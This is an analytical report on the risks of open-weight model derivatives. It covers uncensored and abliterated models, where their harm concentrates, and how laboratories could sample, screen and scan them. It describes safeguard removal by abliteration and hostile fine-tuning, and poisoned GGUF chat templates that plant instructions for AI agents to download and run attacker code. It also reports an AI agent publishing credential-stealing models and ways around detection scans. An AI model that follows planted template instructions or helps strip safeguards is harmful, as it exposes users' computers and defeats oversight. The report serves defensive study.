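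Lin and colleagues looked for the 11,598 safeguard-removed text models in their study on five platforms other than Hugging Face, and found 3,826 of them (33%) on at least one. Nearly all of these were on OpenCSG or ModelScope, which host models for many Chinese users. Hugging Face's download figures don't include downloads from these other sites.

Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware, has its own model registry. In June 2026, five of huihui-ai's abliterated model series had about 534,000 downloads there in total. Ollama may matter more than Hugging Face to people who build applications. Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 GitHub projects that used or recommended an uncensored model. Of these, 43% mentioned Ollama in their instructions, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. One model family, Dolphin, accounted for 30% of the projects, mainly because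 Ollama offers it by default.

A single download can also serve many people. Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service, had over 14,000 active users when Lin and colleagues studied it, and it ran two Dolphin models under new names. The researchers identified 52 such web applications built on uncensored models. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to many models, paid the maker of Dolphin to produce an uncensored version of a Mistral model. Repackagers then published 73 copies of that version on Hugging Face.

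Other hosting companies offer far fewer uncensored models. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one among the 529 models available through OpenRouter. The 201 exposed Ollama hosts with "uncensored" instructions don't show how widely uncensored models are used, since they may have been running ordinary models.

### What people use them for

Nobody has surveyed the people who download these models, and makers receive no record of what users ask a model running on a laptop. The closest substitutes for usage data are the purposes that makers advertise and the applications that developers build.

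Sex and fiction are prominent among the advertised purposes of both the uncensored models and the web applications. Lin and colleagues found purposes in the tags and descriptions of 97% of the uncensored models they studied. About 3,400 models were advertised for erotic or other adult role-play and about 2,400 for adult storytelling, compared with 413 for offensive cybersecurity, which means attacking computer systems, either to test their defences or to break in. One model can appear in several categories. Of the 52 web applications, 37 offered adult role-play and ten offered hacking or malicious code.

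Estimates of how much of this use is malicious depend heavily on the definition. Garcia and colleagues classified a quarter of their 1,643 GitHub projects as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Lin and colleagues reviewed 229 GitHub projects by hand and judged most of them benign and only 14, or 6%, malicious, all of them for adult role-play or storytelling. Garcia and colleagues' malicious group includes hacking and fraud tools, but also projects whose content exploits the lack of safeguards. Their ambiguous group probably includes a lot of ordinary work, since 16% of all the projects process documents. A program that summarises court records, for example, is of little use if its model refuses cases that involve violence.

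Lin and colleagues searched 16,106 listings on three underground forums and found 32 that involved uncensored models. Some sold access to chatbots for writing malicious code, and others explained how to build one at home. Michigan Public reports that a user of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI how much explosive would destroy a building, and that someone on a cybercrime forum recommended Heretic to a person planning scam calls. These cases are direct evidence that some people want such models for serious crimes, but they don't show how many people do or whether the models' answers were any good.

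The most capable derivatives give more reason for concern. Some developers have removed the safeguards from GLM-5.3, a strong Chinese open-weight model, and market the result for cyberattacks. One claims to have tested its version by generating working ransomware. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found in September 2026 that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that it complied with every harmful request in separate tests once its safeguards were removed. Most uncensored models are far smaller than GLM-5.3. Garcia and colleagues found that 41% had between three and eight billion weights, which is small enough to run on ordinary home computers.

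Legitimate users often need answers that a cautious model won't give. Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice, told the US broadcaster NPR that models without safeguards help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre in Nebraska, said that police could use them to simulate possible attacks. A security tester who asks for a sample phishing email makes the same request as a fraudster, and a model can't reliably tell the two apart from the text alone.

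Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, makes a more general case. He compares language models to search engines and regards criminal use as unavoidable because they are tools. He also objects that a few large companies decide what everyone else may ask. He argues that if only powerful people had unrestricted models, they would keep that advantage permanently. His worry about who controls information is reasonable, and refusals do sometimes block harmless questions. But the comparison with search engines is incomplete, because a page of search results doesn't encourage a user's plans. Hunter described abliterated models that cheerfully praised a user's idea of building a bomb, and said this could push an isolated person further towards violence.

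Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thinks giving everyone a finished model is different. The difference was large when abliteration took specialist knowledge, but for small models, Heretic has probably reduced it to a few minutes' work.

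## Does the risk come from a few popular derivatives or from the long tail?

Suppose people have ten million conversations with one popular derivative of Larch, and its fine-tuning adds one harmful answer per 10,000 conversations, or 1,000 in total. Suppose also that a thousand obscure derivatives have 10,000 conversations each, which is another ten million, and that each adds one harmful answer per 1,000 conversations. Each obscure derivative adds only about ten harmful answers, but together they add 10,000. The popular derivative accounts for half of all conversations but only about 9% of the added harmful answers.

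### Harm that grows with use

For use-driven harm, the total risk is a sum over all N derivatives:

R = u₁ · Δp₁ · h₁ + u₂ · Δp₂ · h₂ + … + u_N · Δp_N · h_N

For each derivative, u is the number of conversations people have with it, Δp is how much more likely it is than its parent to give a harmful answer, and h is the average harm from such an answer. A derivative that is as safe as its parent adds no risk, however popular it is.

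A simpler version is enough to compare the head with the tail. Assume that every degraded derivative adds the same harm per conversation. Let S be the head's share of all use, and let p(head) and p(tail) be the proportions of use in each group that go to degraded models. The head carries more than half of the risk only if

S × p(head) > (1 − S) × p(tail)

Suppose the head is the 100 most used of 100,000 derivatives, the tail is the rest, and degraded models account for 2% of use in the head and 20% in the tail. If use follows a power law with an exponent of 1, the head has 43% of use. Multiplying each group's share of use by its degraded fraction gives 0.43 × 0.02 = 0.0086 for the head and 0.57 × 0.20 = 0.114 for the tail, so the head accounts for only about 7% of the risk. With an exponent of 1.5, the head has 93% of use and about 56% of the risk.

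The next table shows the head's share of the risk under other assumptions too:

| Exponent s | Head's share of use | If 2% of head use and 20% of tail use is on degraded models | If 10% is in both | If 20% is in the head and 2% in the tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 18% | 2% | 18% | 68% |
| 1 | 43% | 7% | 43% | 88% |
| 1.5 | 93% | 56% | 93% | 99% |

When popularity is unrelated to safety, as in the 10% column, the head's share of the risk equals its share of use. At the two lower exponents, whether the head or the tail matters more depends on the assumed rates.

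Risk is also uneven within the tail. In the case where the top 100 derivatives carry 7% of the risk, the next 900 carry 31% and the remaining 99,000 carry 62%. Most of the harm can come from obscure models even though an average top-100 derivative carries about 75 times as much risk as an average one in the tail.

### What is measured and what is assumed

The best measurement of S comes from the stricter count by Longpre and colleagues, in which 2,875 popular models account for 49.6% of downloads, a middle group of about 848,000 for 48%, and roughly a million barely used models for 2.4%. If the degradation rate were 2% among the popular models and 20% elsewhere, the popular models would account for about 9% of the risk, the middle group for 87%, and the barely used models for 4%. Even with a rate of only 2% everywhere else, the barely used models would account for more than half of the risk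 only if over 80% of their use were on degraded models. They are therefore unlikely to account for most use-driven harm.

Hugging Face's public download counts give a very different result. The top 44,000 repositories account for 99.2% of downloads and would carry about 93% of the risk at the same assumed rates. But those counts include repeated automatic requests, and 44,000 models are too many to call "a few". Neither set of figures isolates derivatives that generate text, so both are proxies for the number used in the formula.

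The rates of 2% and 20% are assumptions, because no published study appears to measure how the safety of derivatives varies with their downloads. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists evaluating thousands of models as an unsolved technical problem, partly because the models differ so much in design and new ones keep arriving. Every column of the table is consistent with the available evidence.

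The comparison is somewhat firmer for models whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards. These models probably account for 1% to 7% of text-model downloads. In tests by Lin and colleagues, abliterated models answered harmful requests 55 percentage points more often than their parents. Suppose safeguard-removed models account for 3% of all use, and ordinary derivatives answer harmful requests two points more often than their parents on average, as in Han and Takahashi's audit. Ordinary derivatives would then need more than 80% of all use to add as many harmful answers as the safeguard-removed models.

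This calculation assumes that both groups of users make harmful requests equally often. People who seek out an "uncensored" model probably make them more often, which would widen the gap. The two studies also used different tests, so the figures are only a rough guide. Still, in a large share of the cases where a derivative answers a request that the original model would have refused, the user may have chosen the derivative because it doesn't refuse. How much harm follows depends on who is asking, who could be a novelist, a fraudster or somebody in distress.

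The severity of harm also depends on a derivative's tools and on what its users ask. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, the scan of exposed Ollama machines, found that more than 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model run code or operate other software. A model with such access can delete files if it follows a harmful instruction, whereas a model that only writes text needs a person to act on its answer. A coding derivative may stop refusing questions about overdoses without hurting anyone, because programmers rarely ask it such questions.

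### When one suitable model is enough

Access-driven harm doesn't fit the formula, because one dangerous person needs only one download. It depends on whether that person can find or make a model that is both capable enough and willing to help. Suppose k such models are available, and a searcher has the same independent chance q of finding each one and getting it to work. The chance of obtaining at least one is

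1 − (1 − q)^k

If q is 0.3 and there is only one model, the chance is 30%, and removing the model reduces it to zero. With 20 models the chance is 99.92%, and removing one leaves it at 99.89%. Whether the removed model had a million downloads or ten matters only if people find the popular one more easily. (Real searches aren't independent, since somebody who can't get one model to run will probably struggle with the next.)

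Among models of modest capability, substitutes are plentiful. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, reported about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that lack safeguards by design, which anyone could find by searching for "uncensored" or "abliterated". Tools like *Heretic* have since added many more. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each original, made by the original's maker or by other accounts, so deleting one repository leaves copies in other formats, on other accounts and on Ollama.

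For example, Triangle104, a large repackager, had published 936 of the 8,164 compressed copies in that study (11%), and its profile and models later disappeared from Hugging Face. Other accounts had published the remaining 7,228. The largest of these, mradermacher, had about 3,000 discussions on its public request page, where users who can't find a particular copy can ask for a new one.

Someone who can't find a suitable derivative could still make one. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that Waterloo researchers and FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and defeated the safeguards of every one. Some developers try to build safeguards that survive hostile fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps of it may take only minutes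 and cost tens of dollars.

This leads some researchers to place the risk in the base model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for worst-case tests, which follow this reasoning. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise focused on AI safety, and Z.AI, which makes the GLM models. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, they similarly argue that a capability which is acceptable in a model on a company's own servers may be too dangerous in one that anybody can download and alter. On this view, the person who abliterates Larch only exploits a risk that the company created by releasing the model.

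The argument is persuasive as applied to skilled attackers, who don't need anyone else's derivative. It also explains why capability is a better guide to this risk than popularity. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* argues that a weak model can do only limited harm, even without safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* found that the ten most downloaded open-weight models differ widely in capability, so download counts don't show which models are weak.

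The number of substitute models also depends on the task. Thousands of models can write a phishing email, but perhaps only a handful can write a working attack on a web browser. If one of those few were unavailable, some attackers would have to wait for another. The wait might be short, because the leading open models reach the benchmark scores of the best closed ones within two to five months, and a competing release could have the same ability.

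Users can't substitute another model when the harm requires a particular one, as it does for deepfakes. If a man uses a model made to depict his former partner to create sexual images of her, removing that model helps her unless he or someone else makes another. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) consider it generally infeasible to stop the spread of image generators, many of which run on a phone or laptop. But they consider a crackdown on models tailored for such images feasible and justified.

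Images of child sexual abuse don't have to depict a particular child, so offenders can switch models more easily. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making such images, according to Casper and colleagues. In his talk, Casper attributed this to the generators running offline, where there are few opportunities for moderation.

### How much do ease and skill matter?

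Many people stop looking when a model is removed, contrary to what the substitution argument assumes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal from hosting sites as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can still find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere.

If 1,000 people wanted help with fraud or harassment, and 900 of them would give up after a few failed searches, removing every unguarded model that is easy to find could stop most of the 900. Removing only the most popular one would stop hardly any, because they would use the next one in the search results. The other 100, who may be the most dangerous, would keep looking in either case.

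Software developers' choices suggest that ease matters. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found that new GitHub projects using uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025, as Ollama's model registry matured and before Heretic caused a surge of new uncensored models in November. If the number of available models had driven demand, the increase in projects should have come after the surge.

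This evidence is only suggestive. Projects of every kind may have increased in those months, and most people who build an application on an uncensored model aren't criminals. But the popularity of the Dolphin models, which Ollama offers by default, supports the same conclusion. Of the 1,643 projects in the study, 110 mention the messaging app Telegram, where people can use an uncensored model by sending messages to an automated account, without having to choose, download or run a model themselves.

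Lack of skill is becoming less of an obstacle now that Heretic can abliterate a model with a single command. Lin and colleagues found experienced users on underground forums giving newcomers detailed instructions and scripts for building their own versions of commercial crime chatbots.

Hardware is a firmer limit. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models are mainly a risk in the hands of well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power and technical knowledge. They also warn, however, that one professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run. A very large model still won't run on an ordinary laptop, but a user could rent a server or pay a service that hosts it.

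For unskilled misuse, then, the models that matter are the ones people can get and run most easily. Some have high download counts, but others are easy to get because an application offers them by default. A list of the most downloaded Hugging Face repositories would miss some of these models.

### Do a few families carry the risk?

Even if the tail contains hundreds of thousands of derivatives, most descend from a few base models. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the most common models on the exposed Ollama hosts, and SentinelLABS found both a Llama and a Qwen2 model on 40,694 of them. It also found that 48% of hosts had models in the Q4_K_M compression format.

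The researchers call this a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting only one crop, which a single disease can destroy. They also describe a "governance inversion", in which responsibility is scattered among the thousands of unconnected people who run the models, but nearly all of those people depend on what a few laboratories release.

Uncensored models are similarly concentrated. The shares in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* imply that the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families account for roughly 78% of the repositories it found.

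Derivatives with a shared ancestor can inherit the same flaw, which makes harm less frequent but more widespread when it occurs. Suppose a family has 100 derivatives with 10,000 users each, and every derivative has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw. The expected number of people affected is 10,000, whether or not the flaws are independent. If they are independent, usually no more than two derivatives will have one. If all the derivatives inherit the same flaw or none do, there is a 99% chance that nobody is affected and a 1% chance that a million people are.

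The standard deviation measures how far the outcome typically strays from the average. For n derivatives with u users each, a chance q of a flaw in each one, and a correlation ρ between any two, it is

σ = u × √( n · q · (1 − q) · [1 + (n − 1) · ρ] )

In the example, σ is about 10,000 people when the flaws are independent, 33,000 when the correlation is 0.1 and 100,000 when it is 1. The average harm is the same in all three cases, but hospitals could probably cope with a few faulty chatbots a year more easily than with a hundred that failed in the same week.

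Tse and colleagues list such correlated failures among the main accident risks of open-weight models. They mention inherited biases, weaknesses that attackers can exploit and an ability to evade monitoring.

However, fine-tuning changes refusals differently from one derivative to the next, as Han and Takahashi's audit showed, so the models in a family don't all fail together. Kapoor and colleagues accept that reliance on a few models can cause widespread failures, and compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws that affected vast numbers of computers because so many used similar processors. But they argue that open models may reduce the danger because people customise them, which makes their behaviour more varied. Fine-tuning therefore makes derivatives less predictable, but it also gives some protection against them all failing at once.

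Models in the same family can also have less in common than their name suggests. "Llama" covers several generations of models that Meta trained separately, and a flaw in one generation may be absent from the next. SentinelLABS describes a hypothetical failure in which certain input breaks many models with the same compression format at once, but it reports no actual case. If the fault lay in the program that reads the format, a software update could fix it without changes to the models.

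Derivatives inherit ability more reliably than they inherit refusal behavior, and even abliteration often leaves ability mostly intact. Ancestry is therefore a good guide to how much a derivative with its safeguards removed could help an attacker, but a poor guide to whether an ordinary derivative still refuses harmful requests.

### Should only added risk count?

Many dangerous things that an open model can do were possible before its release. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk that open models add to that from closed models, search engines and other existing tools. For example, counting a model's answer as new harm overstates the danger if the answer repeats facts about a virus that anyone can read on Wikipedia.

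Their method has six steps. An analyst describes the threat and who might carry it out, then estimates the risk without open models and the strength of existing defences. The analyst then assesses the evidence that open models add to the risk and how easy it is to defend against the added risk, and states the remaining assumptions and uncertainties. The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

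They also applied the method themselves to two harms. They rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities as low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models to find and fix the flaws first. They rated the marginal risk from sexual images made without consent as considerable. Editing a photograph by hand takes some skill, but almost anyone can use a published model of a particular person.

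Kapoor and colleagues wrote about marginal risk in deliberate misuse, but the formula for use-driven harm already accounts for it. Δp compares a derivative with its parent, so it ignores harmful answers the nurse would have received from Larch anyway. For access-driven harm, marginal risk strengthens the substitution argument. When thousands of unguarded models exist, another one of the same ability adds almost no risk, so the most popular derivative and a newly published obscure one may both matter little. A model adds appreciable risk only if it can do something new or makes an old task much easier.

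The first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right way to evaluate greater openness. Tse and colleagues use marginal risk to decide how much scrutiny a release needs. Open models that surpass the best closed ones need the most, and those far behind need much less. They add that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

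But marginal risk can understate harm when two models are equally good substitutes. Suppose two unguarded models can each help with the same attack, and no other model can. Removing only one wouldn't prevent the attack, so each has a marginal risk of zero, even though removing both would prevent it. Marginal risk is useful for deciding about one model at a time, but adding up the marginal risks of many models doesn't give their total risk.

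The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can also accumulate. If each release adds 5% to the existing risk, each may look acceptable, but after 20 releases the risk is about 2.7 times the original level (1.05²⁰). A developer who compares each new model only with the latest competitors will miss the cumulative increase.

The comparison also goes out of date. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for vulnerabilities with open models. They explicitly assumed that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. By September 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could sometimes write working attacks on known browser flaws. Writing an attack is a different task from finding a flaw, and defenders have better models too, but the low rating from 2024 is no longer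 reliable.

### The answer for each kind of harm

| Harm | Where the risk probably lies | How sure we can be |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers to ordinary users, for instance about overdoses | Popular derivatives and the large middle group; the least used million models add little | Fairly sure about the least used models; unsure about the rest, because the degradation rates are assumptions |
| Encouragement of self-harm or violence by a model chosen because it doesn't refuse | Safeguard-removed derivatives, roughly in proportion to their use | Unsure; rough download figures exist, but no records of conversations |
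| Fraud, harassment and simple malicious code by unskilled people | The unguarded models that are easiest to find and run, including application defaults | Moderately sure; the evidence comes mainly from software developers |
| Weapons or serious cyberattacks by skilled people | The most capable open-weight models, whether or not anyone has published an unguarded version | Fairly sure that popularity is a poor guide; unsure how much the models help |
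| Sexual images of a particular person | The long tail, since each model depicts a different person | Fairly sure; download data show this directly |
| Many derivatives failing at once | A few model families and compression formats | Moderately sure that many users depend on them; unsure how likely such a failure is |

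## Which derivatives should be tested when most cannot be?

Running the 12,538 prompts from Han and Takahashi's audit on 200 models would produce about 2.5 million answers. Running them on all 3.27 million repositories that were public on Hugging Face in late November 2026 would produce about 41 billion, all of which would need judging. The real total would be lower, since many repositories hold models that don't generate text.

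Installation takes time too. Lin and colleagues called it infeasible to test 700,000 models one by one, and estimated that each would take at least ten minutes to install. At that rate, one machine would need 62 years to install every repository on the hub, and a thousand machines would need about three weeks. A large company could do that, but it would still have to pay for generating and judging the models' answers.

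A shorter test costs less but detects only large losses. The audit scored about 1,700 prompts on its safety axis. If a derivative and its parent each refuse about 60% of harmful requests, 1,700 prompts measure the difference to within roughly three percentage points, while 100 prompts measure it to within 14. A hundred prompts are therefore enough to catch a typical abliterated model, which answers harmful requests about 55 points more often than its parent, but not an ordinary fine-tune that has lost two or three points. A tester also has to decide in advance how large a loss makes a derivative "degraded", since the share of degraded models depends on that threshold.

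### Three ways to choose

Suppose a laboratory can run a few hundred full tests and wants to know how much of all use is on degraded derivatives. Suppose also that the 200 most used derivatives account for 49.6% of use, the share Hugging Face gives for the 200 most downloaded models of all kinds. The figure is only illustrative, because it probably belongs to a group of 2,875 models. Other counts differ widely. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) found that 249 of 714,018 models accounted for 80% of public downloads.

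If the laboratory tested only the top 200 derivatives, it would learn exactly which of them are degraded, and their makers could repair them. But it would learn nothing about the derivatives that make up the other 50.4% of use. If degraded models in the top 200 account for 1% of all use, degraded models across the whole hub could account for anywhere from 1% to 51.4%.

It could instead draw 400 models at random, with equal probability. Most of these tests would go to models that hardly anyone uses. By Hugging Face's public counts, 1.5% of repositories have 99.2% of downloads, so about six of the 400 models would come from that group and the other 394 from repositories that together have less than 1% of downloads. Such a sample would be good for estimating the share of published models that are degraded, but very poor for estimating the share of use that involves degraded models.

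A third design is to test all of the top 200 and make 400 draws from the rest, with each model's chance of being drawn proportional to its use. A derivative with 10,000 downloads is a hundred times as likely to be drawn as one with 100.

### From the sample to an estimate

When some models are more likely to enter a sample than others, a simple count of the results can mislead. The usual correction is inverse-probability weighting, which divides each result by the model's chance of selection. A model that had a one-in-ten chance stands for ten models, and one that had a one-in-a-thousand chance stands for a thousand. For n draws, the estimate is

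degraded use = y₁ · u₁/π₁ + y₂ · u₂/π₂ + … + yₙ · uₙ/πₙ

Here y is 1 if the model is degraded and 0 if it isn't, u is its use, and π is its expected number of appearances in n draws. If models are drawn in proportion to use, then π = n · u/U, where U is the total use of all models outside the top 200. Each degraded draw therefore adds u/π = U/n, whatever the model's own use, so the share of draws that are degraded estimates the share of this group's use that goes to degraded models.

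Suppose 60 of the 400 draws turn out to be degraded:

60/400 = 15% of use outside the top 200

0.504 × 15% ≈ 7.6% of all use

7.6% + 1% (from the top 200) = 8.6% of all use

The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85/400) × 0.504 ≈ 1.8 percentage points

The laboratory can thus be fairly confident that between 6.8% and 10.3% of use is on degraded derivatives. The top 200 add nothing to the margin of error because the laboratory tested all of them. In this example, they account for only 1 of the 8.6 percentage points, so repairing every degraded model among them would leave 88% of the use on degraded derivatives unchanged.

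The margin depends on the number of draws and hardly at all on the number of models, so 400 draws would be as informative about three million derivatives as about three thousand. The design needs 600 tests and about 7.5 million answers, less than a five-thousandth of the 41 billion. It also needs one test of each parent model for comparison. If the laboratory instead drew all 600 tests in proportion to use, the margin would widen to about 2.2 points and some popular models would go untested.

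Mistakes in the tests themselves could matter more than the sampling error. Suppose the test misses 20% of degraded models and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. An observed rate of 15% would then correspond to a true rate of

(0.15 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) ≈ 7%

and the estimate for all use would fall from 8.6% to about 4.6%, well outside the stated margin. This is a realistic concern. When Han and Takahashi scored the same answers with one judge instead of three, the measured effect of their safety patch sometimes changed from a gain to a loss. A careful laboratory would have people check a few hundred of the judgments and correct the estimate accordingly.

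The faults in the download counts also carry over to the sampling chances, so the stricter count of one download per user per day would be a better basis for them than the public count.

### Searching for dangerous models

This design doesn't work for access-driven harm. In the stricter count by Longpre and colleagues, models outside the popular group had about 1.1 billion downloads. In 400 draws weighted by use, a model with 50 of those downloads would have about a 1 in 55,000 chance of being picked. If it were picked, the estimate would still count it as a negligible share of use, even if one of the 50 people who downloaded it wanted it for an attack.

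Finding such models requires a directed search, and capability is the best place to start. Derivatives mostly inherit their abilities from their base model, so evaluators can learn a lot about a whole family from one worst-case test of a strong base model with its safeguards removed. Derivatives trained in a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer systems, are exceptions and need their own tests.

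Makers often state such a purpose openly. Stokel-Walker reported in November 2026 that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others remained. Searching names and descriptions would find models like these the day they appear, before anyone has downloaded them.

Testers can also follow links to known unsafe models and data sets, as Lin and colleagues did. Their search found 559 data sets that contained harmful material or had lost their safety-related content. Watching for new models that cite any of these data sets would be far easier than reading three million pages, although a maker who wanted to avoid attention could leave out the citation.

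### How accurate are the cheap screens?

A screen is a quick check used to decide which models should get a full test. The screens that take the least effort use only a model's page. On Lin and colleagues' labelled models, a language model given the pages was right 85% of the time, compared with 74% for the keyword search and 98.9% for their own method, which also uses links between models.

However, half of those labelled models were uncensored, compared with only about 0.4% of models on the whole hub. Suppose the best of these screens checked three million repositories and misclassified 1.15% of the uncensored models and 1.15% of the rest. It would find nearly all of the 12,000 uncensored models but also flag about 34,000 others, so only about a quarter of its flags would be correct. It would still cut the list for closer testing from three million to about 46,000.

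Some of the errors penalise careful makers. The method labelled Meta's Llama-3.2-1B as uncensored partly because its page warns that the model's output can be unpredictable. Hugging Face's own "Not-For-All-Audiences" label, by contrast, appeared too rarely, on only 16.5% of the models that Lin and colleagues classified as uncensored.

No screen of this kind can detect a loss of safety that the maker doesn't know about. Han and Takahashi collected 2,688 derivatives of small models and found safety notes on the model cards of only 147.

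Comparing a derivative's weights or internal activity with its parent's seems more promising, but the results so far are weak. Han and Takahashi compared each derivative's refusal direction, the one that abliteration removes, with its parent's. Across the twenty derivatives, this similarity had a correlation of at most about 0.3 with the overall loss on the four axes. Sushi-Coder, a coding model, had a similarity of 0.97 out of 1, yet it had the largest overall loss among the derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B. One derivative meant to weaken refusals had a similarity of 1.00 because its maker had altered only layers 48 to 63, and Han and Takahashi measured similarity at layer 28.

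*Watch the Weights* (2025) describes another method that examines the difference between a derivative and its base model. It needs a copy of the base weights, and an attacker could defeat it by shuffling the order of the model's internal dimensions. But shuffling would make the difference suspiciously large, so a simple check of its size could reveal the attack.

Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, presents a scan that needs no parent for its first stage. It gives a model pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, such as how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse. It then measures how far apart the two groups lie in the model's internal activity:

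separation = (mean of harmful − mean of harmless)/pooled standard deviation

A model passes if its separation is above 3.5, and a separation below 2 suggests that the model has no safety training. The scan takes 10 to 40 seconds per model. Not counting downloads, one graphics processor could scan 3.27 million models in one to four years, and a hundred could do it in about two weeks at most.

The scan classified 10 of 14 models correctly, or 71%. Half of the 14 were ordinary chat models, so guessing would have got about seven right, and with so few models the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 45% to 88%. The scan correctly flagged one of Mistral's official chat models, which complied with 95% of harmful requests. But it did not flag DarkIdol, an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 that complied with 97%. DarkIdol's separation between harmful and harmless requests was intact, so the model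 apparently still distinguished them but rarely refused the harmful ones.

A second stage compares the model with a clean copy of its parent and is meant to catch alterations that the first stage misses. Messenger's example is an abliterated Gemma 2 model whose refusal direction had a similarity of 0.84 with the original's. But that model would pass the comparison, because the published rule only requires a similarity above 0.8. Only a further check on how much the separation had changed could catch it.

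For some image models, the only lawful way to screen is without producing output. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) points out that generating sexual images of children is illegal in the United States and elsewhere, even for a tester. Its method screens adapters for image generators by feeding random noise into the adapted model, recording the model's internal activity and stopping before it produces a picture. A classifier then compares the average response with those of adapters whose training data are known. The paper reports that this reliably separates harmful adapters from harmless ones on three image generators. The method detects only adapters trained directly on such material, so someone could evade it by combining two harmless-looking adapters to produce such images.

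Even an inaccurate screen can improve the sampling design. Suppose a screen flags models that account for 20% of the use outside the top 200, and half of that use is on degraded models, compared with 6.25% of the unflagged use. The overall rate is still 15%. If the laboratory takes 200 of its 400 draws from each group and weights the results accordingly, it should find about 112 degraded models instead of 60, and the margin of error for this part of the hub falls from 3.5 to 3.0 points. If the screen is poor, the laboratory wastes some tests, but the weighting keeps the estimate unbiased.

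### Checking every file for malware

Testers can check every model for some faults instead of sampling. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan on 26 November 2026 of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for malicious files. Five were malicious, and they had been downloaded a total of 2,428 times by the next day. There were probably fewer victims than the title suggests, since one person can download a file twice and many people may never have run the hidden code.

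All five were GGUF models advertised as uncensored or abliterated. Two came from an account called Mir2k and contained a Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. The program was stored after the last weights in the file, in a part that the software that runs models never reads. Mir2k had also changed the chat template, a short script that prepares each conversation for the model. The new template added an instruction to begin every reply with a command that would unpack and start the hidden program if the user ran it. The other three models, from an account called timdedid, targeted AI agents that can run commands. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the template inserted an order to download and run a script whenever a user's message contained the phrase "What is".

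A random sample of 400 from the 3.27 million models would have included one of these five only about once in 1,600 attempts. Checking everything was possible because the faults have known locations. A GGUF file begins with a table of where each block of weights is, so a program can calculate where the file should end and look for anything beyond that point. The program can also read the template as ordinary text. Neither step involves running the model. It was still a large job, since the hub had 226,310 GGUF repositories with 2.56 petabytes of weights, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026).

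Behaviour is much harder to check than a hidden program at the end of a file, because a dangerous answer isn't stored in any one place. A tester has to run the model and ask the right question, and a model that refuses 12,538 requests may still comply with the next one. Whether a derivative discusses lethal doses, for example, can depend on the wording of the question or the instructions that came before it. Someone must then decide whether the answer is harmful and compare it with the parent model's.

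File scans can also miss malicious repositories. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes how, two days before the big scan, an AI agent published models on Hugging Face that steal login details. One repository contained no weights, and Hugging Face's automatic checks did not flag it. The company disabled all 13 of the agent's repositories the same day.

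Once a scan has identified a bad file, exact copies are easy to find by their digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but that a file with the same fingerprint as one from those repositories was still available on Ollama, with 173 downloads. Matching fingerprints doesn't help with ordinary derivatives for long, because compressing a model again or changing a single weight produces a new fingerprint.

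### When to test

A ranking by downloads identifies popular models only after people have started using them. In May 2026, somebody published a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter that installed a password stealer on Windows computers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it topped Hugging Face's list of trending models with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, a number the attacker had probably inflated to make the model look trustworthy. HiddenLayer found the malicious code while the model was still near the top of the list (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository*, 2026). A laboratory that drew up its test list once a month would probably have learned of the model only after its removal.

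A growth trigger would react sooner. The laboratory could test any derivative once it passes, say, 1,000 downloads by different users, or once its downloads multiply within a day. At the reported rate, the fake Privacy Filter would have passed 1,000 downloads in about five minutes. Inflated counts do little harm here, since an attacker who fakes downloads only causes the derivative to be tested earlier.

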